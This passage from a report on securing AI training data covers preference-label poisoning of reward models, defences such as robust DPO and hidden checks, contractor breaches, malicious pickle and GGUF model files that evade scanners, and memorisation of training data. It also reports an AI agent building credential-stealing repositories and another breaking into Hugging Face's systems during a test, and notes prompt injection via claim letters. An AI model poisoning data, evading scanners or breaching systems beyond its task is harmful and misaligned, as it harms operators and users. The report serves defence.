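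The test favoured the attacker, who had the whole dataset and a reward model already trained on it, neither of which a single annotator has. But an annotator could probably still recognise many of the pairs that matter most for safety, such as a plainly harmful request with one refusal and one helpful reply. The experiment also stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot trained with one of these reward models would have changed.

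Kusaka and colleagues studied a malicious annotator who can change labels but not the prompts or answers, which they consider the most realistic case. They show that an attacker can often get the same result by flipping fewer labels than an existing attack does. A reward model represents each pair of answers as a list of features. If there are far more pairs than features, many different sets of flips have the same effect on the model, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. Their proofs assume that the attacker can adjust label probabilities smoothly and that the features stay fixed, but experiments also showed a reduction in flips. Attackers may therefore have more ways to reduce the number of flips if a dataset grows while the reward model stays the same size.

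### Large poisoned sets in theory

Some theory suggests that larger preference datasets are harder to poison. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many preference pairs an attacker must add to an existing dataset to force a chosen behaviour on the model. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If that held for every attack, a company could protect itself by collecting more preferences.

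For flips, Yang and colleagues prove a simple minimum. If the attacker must change the total gradient by an amount G to make the target behaviour the end point of training, then

$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{G}{2\beta}$$

because no single flip can change it by more than 2β. The total gradient is a sum over all pairs. Doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles G for the same target, and with it the minimum number of flips. So flipping and adding labels appear to follow the same rule, as long as the attacker wants to overrule what the whole dataset teaches. A smaller β weakens every flip, but it weakens every correct label by the same factor.

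The experiment with 510 flips doesn't contradict this. Shi and colleagues reported the flips as shares of one dataset and didn't test whether 510 would have the same effect in a dataset ten times as large. Their target was also narrow. In the theory of Nika and colleagues, the attacker wants the model to match a target across all prompts, so every clean pair can counteract the poison. An attacker who cares about one subject has to outweigh only the pairs relevant to it. The near-constant numbers of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors are an extreme case, because clean data does almost nothing to counteract the poison there. Sanderson and colleagues showed that poisoning an earlier training stage can also lower the number needed.

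A defender should therefore compare the number of flipped labels with the number of pairs on the same subject, rather than with the size of the whole dataset. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 preference pairs for its agent, and 1,000 of them concern whether to release a payment. Someone who flips 510 of those has changed about 0.5% of the dataset but more than half of the payment pairs. The insurer should count its pairs by subject and note how many people labelled each one.

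### Training methods that tolerate flips

If flips were random and their rate known, a correction to the loss would remove their average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used in robust DPO:

$$\ell_{robust} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the share of flipped labels, and the second term is the loss with the label reversed. With ε at 10%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed one a weight of −0.125, which subtracts the expected contribution of the flips. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. According to the guide, ε is between 5% and 20% for most real annotation.

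The correction is nearly useless against the attack by Shi and colleagues, which flipped the label on every pair the attacker chose but only 0.5% of labels overall. At that overall rate, the correction's weights are about 1.005 and −0.005, so training would barely change.

Other methods give suspicious pairs less weight or remove them. *PORT* (2026) points out that some of these lose DPO's advantage of not needing a separate reward model, and may discard a whole pair because of a few bad words. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested several methods on flips that were more likely for some pairs than others. Ordinary DPO and a variant called SimPO deteriorated fastest as flips increased, and three older robust methods did moderately better. The paper's own method did best, but this is the least surprising result because the method assumes the kind of flips used in the test.

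*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes two methods that, unlike those above, are designed for an adversary. Both use the constant shift in the gradient that each flip causes. Before training, the defender scores each pair by how far flipping its label would move the gradient. The hard version deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the most flips the defender expects. The soft version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to guess which labels are false, and a pair's score is the same whether or not someone has flipped it.

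The tests used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 48,000 of the labels (30%) flipped. They measured the distance between each resulting model and a model trained with standard DPO on clean labels, where zero means identical answers.

| Attack | Standard method | Hard deletion | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the pairs with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
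| Flips chosen to reach a particular target | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

In the second row, all the methods also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Deletion reduced the deviation by 88% against the first attack, but this was a very favourable case because the attacker had flipped the kind of pair that the method deletes. Against an attacker with a specific aim, deletion reduced the deviation by only 9.3% and the soft version by 4.9%.

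The method's drawback is that it discards clean data. When K is 48,000, only 112,000 pairs remain for training, and the discarded pairs are the most informative ones. Yang and colleagues found that for smaller attacks, this loss can do more harm than the attack would have done. The defender must also choose K in advance. If the true number of flips is higher, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is much lower, the defender has deleted good data unnecessarily. The main tests used simple models that worked from 384 fixed features per text, and the guarantees don't extend to full language models.

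For now, a company with a few dishonest annotators would gain little from training this way. The scores may be more useful for choosing which pairs to label a second time. That would avoid deleting any pairs, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Removing doubtful pairs can help slightly even without an attack. When Shi and colleagues dropped the 4% of pairs that contributed least to safety, two safety scores rose, one from 92.3 to 94.2 and the other from 94.9 to 96.5. Dropping more brought no further gain. They didn't try this on data they had poisoned.

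### Overlapping labels

The oldest control is to have several people label the same item and take the majority. Suppose 10% of annotators collude and the software assigns items at random. With one label per item, they decide 10% of the items. With three labels, they hold a majority when at least two of the three are colluders:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8% of items. With five labels, the figure is 0.86%. Five labels cost five times as much as one, so going from three to five adds two-thirds to the bill in order to remove another two percentage points.

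Assigning pairs to annotators at random protects the labels as much as the vote does. To repeat the attack of Shi and colleagues, the colluders would have to control the labels of 510 particular pairs. Under random assignment, they would decide about 51 of these with one label per pair, about 14 with three labels, and about 4 with five. They could also flip other pairs they controlled, but those would be a roughly random selection, and random flips had little effect on the safety score. If annotators can pick their own tasks, this protection disappears, because the colluders will all pick the same ones.

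It is also weak in small pools. Suppose only five people are qualified to judge medical claims in Polish, and two of them collude. If each item goes to three of the five, both colluders are among the three 30% of the time. One person with several accounts has the same effect, so the 10% must refer to people, not logins.

Majority voting also reduces label quality when annotators disagree because a question is hard, since it turns a divided opinion into a confident label. Keeping the individual votes preserves the disagreement and lets the team look for pairs of annotators who are wrong on the same items unusually often.

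### Hidden checks

A cheaper control is to mix in items whose correct label the team already knows. An annotator who mislabels 5% of items at random will get at least one of 50 such checks wrong with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92$$

The rule that gives the 92% figure also catches many careful annotators. An annotator with an error rate of 2% gets at least one of the 50 checks wrong 64% of the time. A usable rule has to tolerate some errors, so it needs more checks.

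| Chance of failing | Annotator with 5% errors | Annotator with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 checks, fail at 1 error | 92% | 64% |
| 50 checks, fail at 3 errors | 46% | 8% |
| 200 checks, fail at 7 errors | 88% | 11% |

Even with 200 checks, about one careful annotator in nine would fail under the rule, so a failure should lead to a review of that person's work rather than immediate dismissal. The check items also need correct labels, because if 3% of them are wrong, a perfect annotator will be marked wrong on six out of 200.

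Hidden checks are much weaker against an annotator who mislabels only one kind of item. Suppose that kind makes up 2% of the work and the annotator deliberately gets every one wrong. If the team draws its 50 checks at random, there is a 36% chance that they include no items of this kind. The chance of three or more errors is 8%, the same as for the careful annotator in the table, so the number of errors can't distinguish the two.

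The remedy is to choose checks by subject, since this annotator would fail every check on the targeted subject. The team has to decide in advance which subjects an attacker would care about. At the insurer, these are payments, named repair shops and any claim just above or below a limit. The team should also replace the checks regularly, since annotators who compare notes will recognise repeated items. Claims labelled by investigators need targeted checks too. A second investigator who doesn't know the first one's verdict should relabel a sample from every repair shop that sends many claims, because the current monthly recheck could easily miss a single shop.

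### Labelling contractors

Many companies buy labels from firms that recruit thousands of annotators. The client has a contract with the firm but knows nothing about the individual annotators, who may not know who the client is either. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor, a supplier to several leading AI developers, doesn't tell its workers whose model they are training. This protects the client's plans, but a worker who notices something wrong has nobody at the client to tell.

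Two exposures show what such firms hold. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large supplier, was using public Google Docs to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents with thousands of pages, including instructions and training data. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable. No outsider is reported to have changed anything, but altering an instruction would have been more efficient than bribing annotators, since everyone who followed it would have made the same error. Overlapping labels wouldn't have exposed the error, because the annotators would have agreed.

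Mercor was breached in March 2026 after attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. Many other LiteLLM users were also affected. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Mercor confirmed the incident but not the amount, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

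Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, calls expert-data firms a potential weak link because one break-in can expose the investments of several developers. The thieves who broke into Mercor allegedly offered its data for $1 million, less than the company pays its contractors in a day. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much annotated data this included. The public accounts describe theft and don't mention altered labels. But stolen guidelines or hidden check items would make later sabotage easier, so a client should replace its check items if either is stolen from its supplier.

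A client can ask for several things in the contract:

- Each label comes with a stable code for the person who gave it, including the votes that lost. A file of majority labels alone makes collusion invisible.
- The client writes some of the hidden checks itself and doesn't tell the supplier which items they are.
- The supplier names any subcontractors, and the same rules on access and checks apply to them.
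- Annotators see only the items assigned to them, and only named staff can edit the instructions.

These terms raise the price and limit which suppliers will bid. Closer surveillance of annotators is a more doubtful remedy. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spied on its AI trainers. Whether or not the accusations are true, recording workers' behaviour creates more data that could be stolen. The data taken from Mercor appears to include identity documents and recordings of contractors' faces and voices.

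### Labels written by language models

A language model can label items for a fraction of the price of human annotators, and it has no personal ties to people who would benefit from a particular label. On average, its judgements can be close to those of people. To check their method, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators rate 500 patterns from the reward model for relevance to safety on a five-point scale. The ratings were identical for more than 80% of the patterns and never differed by more than two points.

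Average agreement doesn't capture the main risk, which is that one model makes the same errors throughout the dataset. If three people each err on 5% of items independently, their majority is wrong on 0.7%. If the insurer instead asks one model with the same error rate each question three times, the majority will be wrong nearly 5% of the time, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A model's misunderstanding then affects the entire dataset, rather than the few hundred claims one investigator would label. The insurer's rule that recorded small claims as honest caused the same kind of systematic error without any AI.

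Using two models from different developers helps only where their errors differ, and models trained on much the same web text may make many of the same errors. Items on which the two models disagree are still good candidates for human review. Reviewers also need to check a sample of the items on which the models agree, again chosen by subject.

If a model labels claims after reading the attached letters, a claimant could set a claim's label by putting a prompt injection in a letter. This is the same indirect write access that claimants have through the payments agent. The insurer could limit the damage by giving the model only the fields it needs, and by sending to an investigator any claim that the model labelled honest but an older rule flagged. Storing the model's version and instructions with every label, as with the assistant's sample answers, would let the team find all the labels that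 share an error, which is harder when two hundred people have each made the mistake differently.

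## Protecting stored datasets and model files

Other people and programs can change a correct label after an investigator saves it and before the classifier trains on it. Suppose an employee with write access runs a script at 1:50 every night that changes 11 of the repair shop's 30 fraud labels to "honest". The classifier retrains at 2:00, and the script changes the labels back at 3:00. The 11 wrong labels are enough to stop the classifier from flagging the shop, but anyone who inspects the database during the day finds 30 correct fraud labels.

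Stored data can be altered between the time it is checked and the time it is used. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Every check at collection or labelling leaves this gap open for as long as the data stays in storage. If a team checks a dataset once and trains on it for a year, someone could tamper with it at any point in that year.

### Checking again when training starts

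The remedy is to repeat the check at the moment of use, against a record that the attacker can't change:

1. When someone admits data, a program computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes into a list, together with the dataset's version and date.
2. The program signs the list with a key that nobody who edits the data can use.
3. When the training job starts, it verifies the signature and confirms that the version is the one approved for this run.
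4. The job copies the listed files to a place where nobody else can write, hashes the copies and trains only on those. Hashing the originals and then reading them again would leave a smaller gap of the same kind.
5. If a hash doesn't match or a file is missing, the job stops and alerts someone.
6. The job stores the hash of the list with the finished weights, so that the team can later tell which data produced them.

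The NSA guidance recommends a similar check on the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the team should abort the training and audit the whole database. The team also needs a good copy to restore. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, a strategist at the security company Sysdig advises backing up model weights as rigorously as databases.

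The insurer's claims software should sign each label when the investigator saves it, so that a script writing directly to the database can't produce a valid signature. If a program instead signs the claims when it exports them at 1:55, it also certifies the 11 false labels.

Hashing is quick, taking about 17 minutes per terabyte on one processor core at one gigabyte per second. Legitimate corrections that somebody forgot to sign cause more trouble, since each one stops the job and leaves the classifier a day out of date. A team that tires of these interruptions may add an override, which an attacker could also use.

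Even a very short gap between checking a model and fetching the rest of its files can matter. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets, maintains Diffusers, a library for loading models that generate images, video and audio. The library fetched a model's configuration, checked whether it called for outside code, and then fetched the rest in a second request. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three flaws that researchers at Zafran Labs traced to this gap.

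One flaw let an attacker change the configuration between the two requests. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and only a first download was vulnerable. But if thousands of people download a model, an attacker who briefly publishes a malicious version will probably reach some of them. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

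### Hashes, signatures, trees and logs

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but finding any two files with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸. The lower figure applies when the supplier is the attacker, who could prepare two files with the same hash, a harmless one for inspection and a harmful one for training. Researchers have produced matching pairs for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a team shouldn't rely on either.

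The signer computes a digital signature from a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An attacker who changes the file can recompute the hash but can't sign it without the private key. An old signature stays valid, though, so an attacker could replace the current dataset with last year's and its signature. The job that loads the dataset therefore also has to check its version.

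For a large dataset, a hash tree makes it cheap to check one file at a time. The program hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains at the top:

$$h_{parent} = H(h_{left} \,\|\, h_{right})$$

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two hashes end to end. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million files need 20 levels. To prove that one file belongs to the dataset, a program supplies the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path from that file to the top. The verifier recomputes the path and compares the result with the signed top hash. The proof takes 640 bytes, whereas the full list of hashes would take 32 megabytes. Doubling the dataset adds one hash to the proof.

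An append-only log records changes in order, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone else, such as an outside auditor, must regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

| Method | Attacker it stops | Attacker it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the data | None who can write to that store, only accidental damage | Anyone who can change both the file and its hash |
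| Signed list or signed hash tree | Someone who can write to the store but has no signing key | Someone who has stolen or been given the key |
| Append-only log, with its latest hash held elsewhere | An administrator who rewrites or deletes history | Someone who adds a false new entry |

The NSA guidance recommends an append-only, signed database but allows for organisations that may need to delete old material. The insurer can do both by keeping only hashes in that database and the claims in an ordinary store. A short record, such as a date of birth, is easy to recover from its hash by trying every possible value. The program should therefore add a random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

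### Insiders with a valid key

None of these methods stops an authorised person who signs bad data. To verify a signature s on data D, a program computes

$$\text{Verify}\big(\text{public key},\; H(D),\; s\big)$$

and the result is true or false. Whether the labels in D are correct has no effect on the result. If an investigator records a friend's fraudulent claim as honest, the software signs the label, the log accepts it, and every later check succeeds. The same happens if an outsider takes over the investigator's account.

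The agencies recommend that each person who revises the data sign the revision. Signatures help investigators and may deter some people from tampering, but by the time an investigation starts, the model has already learned from the data.

Separation of duties requires a second person to approve the change. Suppose 20 people have approval rights, two of them are colluding, and one of the two submits false labels. If the software picks the approver at random from the other 19, the accomplice gets the request one time in 19. But an honest approver must also notice the problem. If honest approvers miss it two-thirds of the time, the false labels get through with probability

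$$\frac{1}{19} + \frac{18}{19} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.68$$

If they miss it only a tenth of the time, the figure falls to about 15%. The quality of the review therefore matters more here than the number of dishonest colleagues. An approver given a dataset of 100,000 claims will notice nothing, but one shown that 11 labels for a single shop have changed from "fraudulent" to "honest" can ask why.

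Nobody at the insurer will approve every new claim before the nightly run, but a program could sign ordinary additions and send only changes to existing labels to a person. That would catch the script from the beginning of this section, but not the sixty claims that entered with the default label "honest", because the program would have signed them as ordinary additions. A second person should also have to approve any change to the training job's list of trusted keys, because anyone who can add a key can approve their own data.

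### The agencies' ten practices

The joint guidance of May 2025 lists ten practices. Some protect the integrity of data, and others only its confidentiality.

| Practice | Threat it addresses | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Bad data from outside, changes nobody can trace | Integrity |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Altered or damaged files | Integrity |
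| 3. Sign data and its revisions | Changes by people without a key | Integrity |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Attackers on the machines that process data | Both |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Accounts with more access than they need | Both |
| 6. Encrypt data | Interception and theft | Mainly confidentiality |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Theft of data from a device | Confidentiality |
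| 8. Apply privacy-preserving techniques | Disclosure of personal details | Confidentiality |
| 9. Delete data securely | Recovery of data from discarded drives | Confidentiality |
| 10. Reassess risks regularly | New threats and forgotten systems | Both, indirectly |

An organisation could follow all of practices 6 to 9 and still train on false labels. Encrypting data in transit does partly protect its integrity, because TLS, the protocol the agencies recommend, detects changes made during transfer.

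Federated learning, one of the techniques under practice 8, can make integrity harder to protect. Several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records, so nobody can inspect all the data.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run an attacker's commands when they are loaded, before the model produces any output. The best-known format with this weakness is pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a Python function and call it with values from the file. Complicated models need these instructions, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer. Those commands have the same access as whoever loaded the file, which on a training machine often includes the datasets and the keys to other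 stores. Testing the model's answers can't prevent the attack, because the file has to be loaded before the model can be tested.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights, so its files contain no instructions for a loader to execute. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the format has passed independent security audits. The risk from ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats that allow code injection, while *PickleBall* says that attackers could abuse it in particular settings but that nobody has observed a real attack.

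A load setting can also reduce the risk from existing pickle files. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has a "weights-only" mode that blocks any function outside a short approved list, and newer versions turn it on by default. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that safer formats and settings like this one "rarely have significant downsides". But Kellas and colleagues found that the mode blocked at least one model in 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, which suggests that problems are more common. Some libraries switch the mode off so that their own models will load, and users may not know this.

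The PickleBall tool determines in advance which functions a given library's models need and allows only those. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A team using it would still need another way to handle the harmless models that it doesn't load.

Pickle seems to be becoming less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of any age and the second only new ones, so they don't show that old files have disappeared. Repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month at the time of the first study. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors versions, so many users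 may never have loaded the pickle file.

### What scanners have missed

Hugging Face scans uploaded models and displays warnings. Most scanners look for the names of functions that are known to be dangerous, or for names missing from an approved list. Qin and colleagues tested three of them and found several kinds of failure:

- None of the three could scan files that packaged the pickle data in a way the scanner didn't expect but the machine learning framework could still load.
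- In another attack, the file changes a lookup table so that a harmless-looking instruction calls a dangerous function. ModelScan missed every example and Fickling couldn't scan them, while PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught them all.
- PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. This sample consisted of files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe or had no valid scan result for, so the rate for ordinary files may be lower.

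Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 9,544 pickle files in the study, about 7%, so a file without a warning may not have been scanned. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the benchmark contains attacks the researchers already knew about, and attackers can now study the scanner.

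Safer formats still require caution. In November 2026, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. Their files used GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. Unlike pickle files, GGUF files don't run code when loaded, but they include a template that shapes every prompt.

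In the main campaign, the attackers hid malware at the end of the files and only later changed the template so that the model would print a command for unpacking it. A scan at the time of publication could have found nothing wrong with the template. The figure of 2,428 counts downloads, although the title uses the word "victims", and a user would still have had to run the command. Five in more than three million is a very low rate, but a scan finds only the methods it is designed to detect.

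ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes research by the security company JFrog on the other campaign, in which an AI agent filled repositories with code for stealing credentials. One repository contained no model weights and drew no warning. If a user turned on the setting that trusts code from the repository, the code ran before the loader read any weights, so the format of the weights made no difference. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

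A company that downloads models should refuse by default to run code from model repositories, and should request a fixed version by its hash so that it doesn't receive any later changes the owner makes. If only a pickle file exists, the company can convert it to Safetensors on an isolated machine with no credentials, then sign and store the result. Conversion removes the executable instructions but leaves the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them.

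### What a downloaded base model inherits

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from the maker's weights, so it also builds on data it has never seen. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three stages of clean training and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. A base model can also reveal personal details from its maker's data, even if the company's own data contains none.

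The NSA guidance calls for makers of base models, as well as suppliers of datasets, to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Either can truthfully certify this without having checked the data, so a buyer should ask how the model maker filtered the data and what tests it ran.

A model signature proves that a file is the one the key's owner published. This protects against someone replacing the file on a download site or in the company's own store, but a maker who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the poisoned weights. The signature stops applying once anyone changes the file. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it produces new weights with a new hash, so whoever makes the change has to sign the result and record the version it came from.

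An AI bill of materials can hold these records. For the insurer's assistant, it would list the base model and its version, the fine-tuning datasets and their hashes, the software libraries, and the supplier of each. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the insurer can search its bills of materials and within minutes find every model that used it. But a bill contains only what someone entered, so if the base model's maker doesn't disclose its data, the insurer can't list it. Even a complete bill doesn't show how the model behaves.

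Rebuilding the model would be a stronger test for tampering. The Australian Signals Directorate describes reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes the components and instructions so that a user can build the model and compare its hash with the developer's. This is feasible for a small classifier, provided the team fixes the random numbers and the order of the data. For a large language model, it would require a full pretraining run, and differences in how processors round numbers can change the hash even if nobody has tampered with the model.

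An alternative that takes less work is for the training service to sign a statement that data matching a particular list of hashes went into a run and a particular weights file came out. The developer shouldn't hold the service's signing key, because it could then sign a false statement itself. A customer that uses a model through a supplier's online service, like the insurer, has no file to hash. It can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and rerun its own tests after each change.

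### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The exposures at Scale AI and Mercor involved labelling firms, but Hugging Face, which was breached in July 2026, stores models and datasets for others. An OpenAI agent broke into the company's internal systems while running a test of the agent's hacking ability. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that caused the site's processing service to run code, so datasets need the same caution on loading as model files.

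Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to its test, and the attack affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

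OpenAI first said that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. But according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and concluded that network restrictions had blocked the agent from the main production database, and that the agent had reached a separate internal database that held the five datasets.

Hugging Face also found no database write from the machines it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that such findings are limited to the evidence reviewed, and that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the attacker had no write access. The reconstructed attack began on 9 July, so a customer who had recorded its models' hashes before then could check the files on the site against them without relying on Hugging Face's logs.

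## Limiting what a model reveals of its training data

Hashes can show that someone changed a dataset, but not that someone read it. Once a model has trained on a file, people may be able to get parts of the file from the model without having access to the file itself. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its staff assistant on 5,000 letters about fraud investigations, kept in a folder that only ten investigators are allowed to open. All 3,000 employees can use the assistant. If the model memorises part of a letter, any of them could recover it by asking the right question, and the folder's access log would show only the training job.

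Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, illustrate the same problem with pay policies that only HR may see. They add that a model can reveal a policy by paraphrasing it, without having memorised any of its sentences, and that employees can come across such an answer by accident.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce training text it has memorised. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It can do harm even if the record's contents stay hidden. If a model was trained on an insurer's investigation letters,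 for example, anyone who learns that one of them was about a particular claimant knows that the insurer suspected that person.

In the standard extraction test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and count a success if it produces the remaining 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Shorter matches are unreliable evidence of memorization, because a good model can often guess the next few words of a text it has never seen.

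The most direct measure of memorisation, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines, compares how well models do on an example with and without it in their training data. This takes many training runs. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, instead compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, the beginnings of 5,000 older and 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages. It produced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it couldn't have memorised. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

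Memorised text can also be impractical to extract. By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could expect to extract within 100,000 attempts each. The memorised passages that were hardest to extract would take around 10²¹ attempts.

Membership inference usually relies on the loss, which tends to be lower for records the model trained on. Researchers score a method by how often it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) found that one recent method scored above 0.96 on several fine-tuned models. But it scored only 0.544 at predicting which training records an attacker could extract, so a team can't rely on it to identify the most exposed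 records.

### What raises the risk

Early experiments recovered hundreds of training sequences word for word, including rare and sensitive ones, just by querying a model. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), later work showed that the amount of text that can be extracted grows with model size and with repetition in the training data. Researchers then extracted training text from commercial systems despite the systems' safeguards.

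Noor and colleagues measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects what a model reproduces. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on ordinary tasks and on 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They assumed an attacker who knew the text before each value. In a separate test, they trained the largest model, Gemma 2, on different numbers of copies of the same 50 values. It reproduced none of the values after one copy of each, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. The other models needed more repetition, and one reproduced fewer than half of its values even at fifty copies.

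These models were trained on three passes over the data, so a value that appeared ten times in the data entered training thirty times. Extra passes over a small dataset should have much the same effect as extra copies, although the experiment didn't vary the number of passes. The training also taught the models to fill in missing private details, which helped the attacker.

Repetition explains less of what models memorise from real records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital reports. Names appeared only in the reports, never in the plans, but the models still memorised some of them. A name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models reproduced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent,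 yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. The researchers suspect that the text around a name, and how useful that text is for the task, matter more than frequency.

Larger models also produced more correct names, but some of these were guesses. When prompted with the text before a name, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the right name 51 times before it was trained on the hospital's private records and 40 times afterwards. A team that tested the model only after this training would have counted all 40 as leaks.

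### Personal data and credentials on the public web

Web text contains a lot of personal data. For *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected names with matching email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public training corpus. They then prompted a 13-billion-parameter model trained on mC4 with the 100 tokens that came before each address or number. The model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

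Most of these successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, for example a phone number that differed from the fax number by one digit. Without such clues, the success rate was close to zero. This is good evidence that personal details from web pages can rarely be retrieved, at least from models of this kind. A person may still object if the model guesses their address correctly, but someone who could guess it from the name gains little from the model.

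Web crawls also pick up passwords and access keys that people publish by mistake. Luo and colleagues didn't test these, and their explanation wouldn't apply, because nobody can guess a random key from its context. A model that outputs a working key has almost certainly memorised it. Judging by the repetition experiments, a key that many programmers have copied is probably at greater risk than one on a single page. The owner of a published key should revoke it without waiting for evidence that a model has learned it. The insurer should also scan its own training data for keys and revoke any it finds, because its staff may already have seen them.

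### Leaving data out, removing duplicates and masking

A model can't memorise data it wasn't trained on, so leaving data out is the most reliable control. The fraud classifier doesn't need claimants' names. The assistant could retrieve investigation letters, subject to each reader's permissions, instead of being trained on them. However, the model then learns less about the work, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds such knowledge better than retrieval does.

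If the Gemma 2 result carried over, removing duplicates so that a phone number appeared once instead of ten times would lower the chance of extraction from 90% to nearly zero. But the usual tools look for repeated passages, so they would miss a claimant's phone number that appears in ten different letters. The insurer should therefore also count how often each phone number, email address and account number appears.

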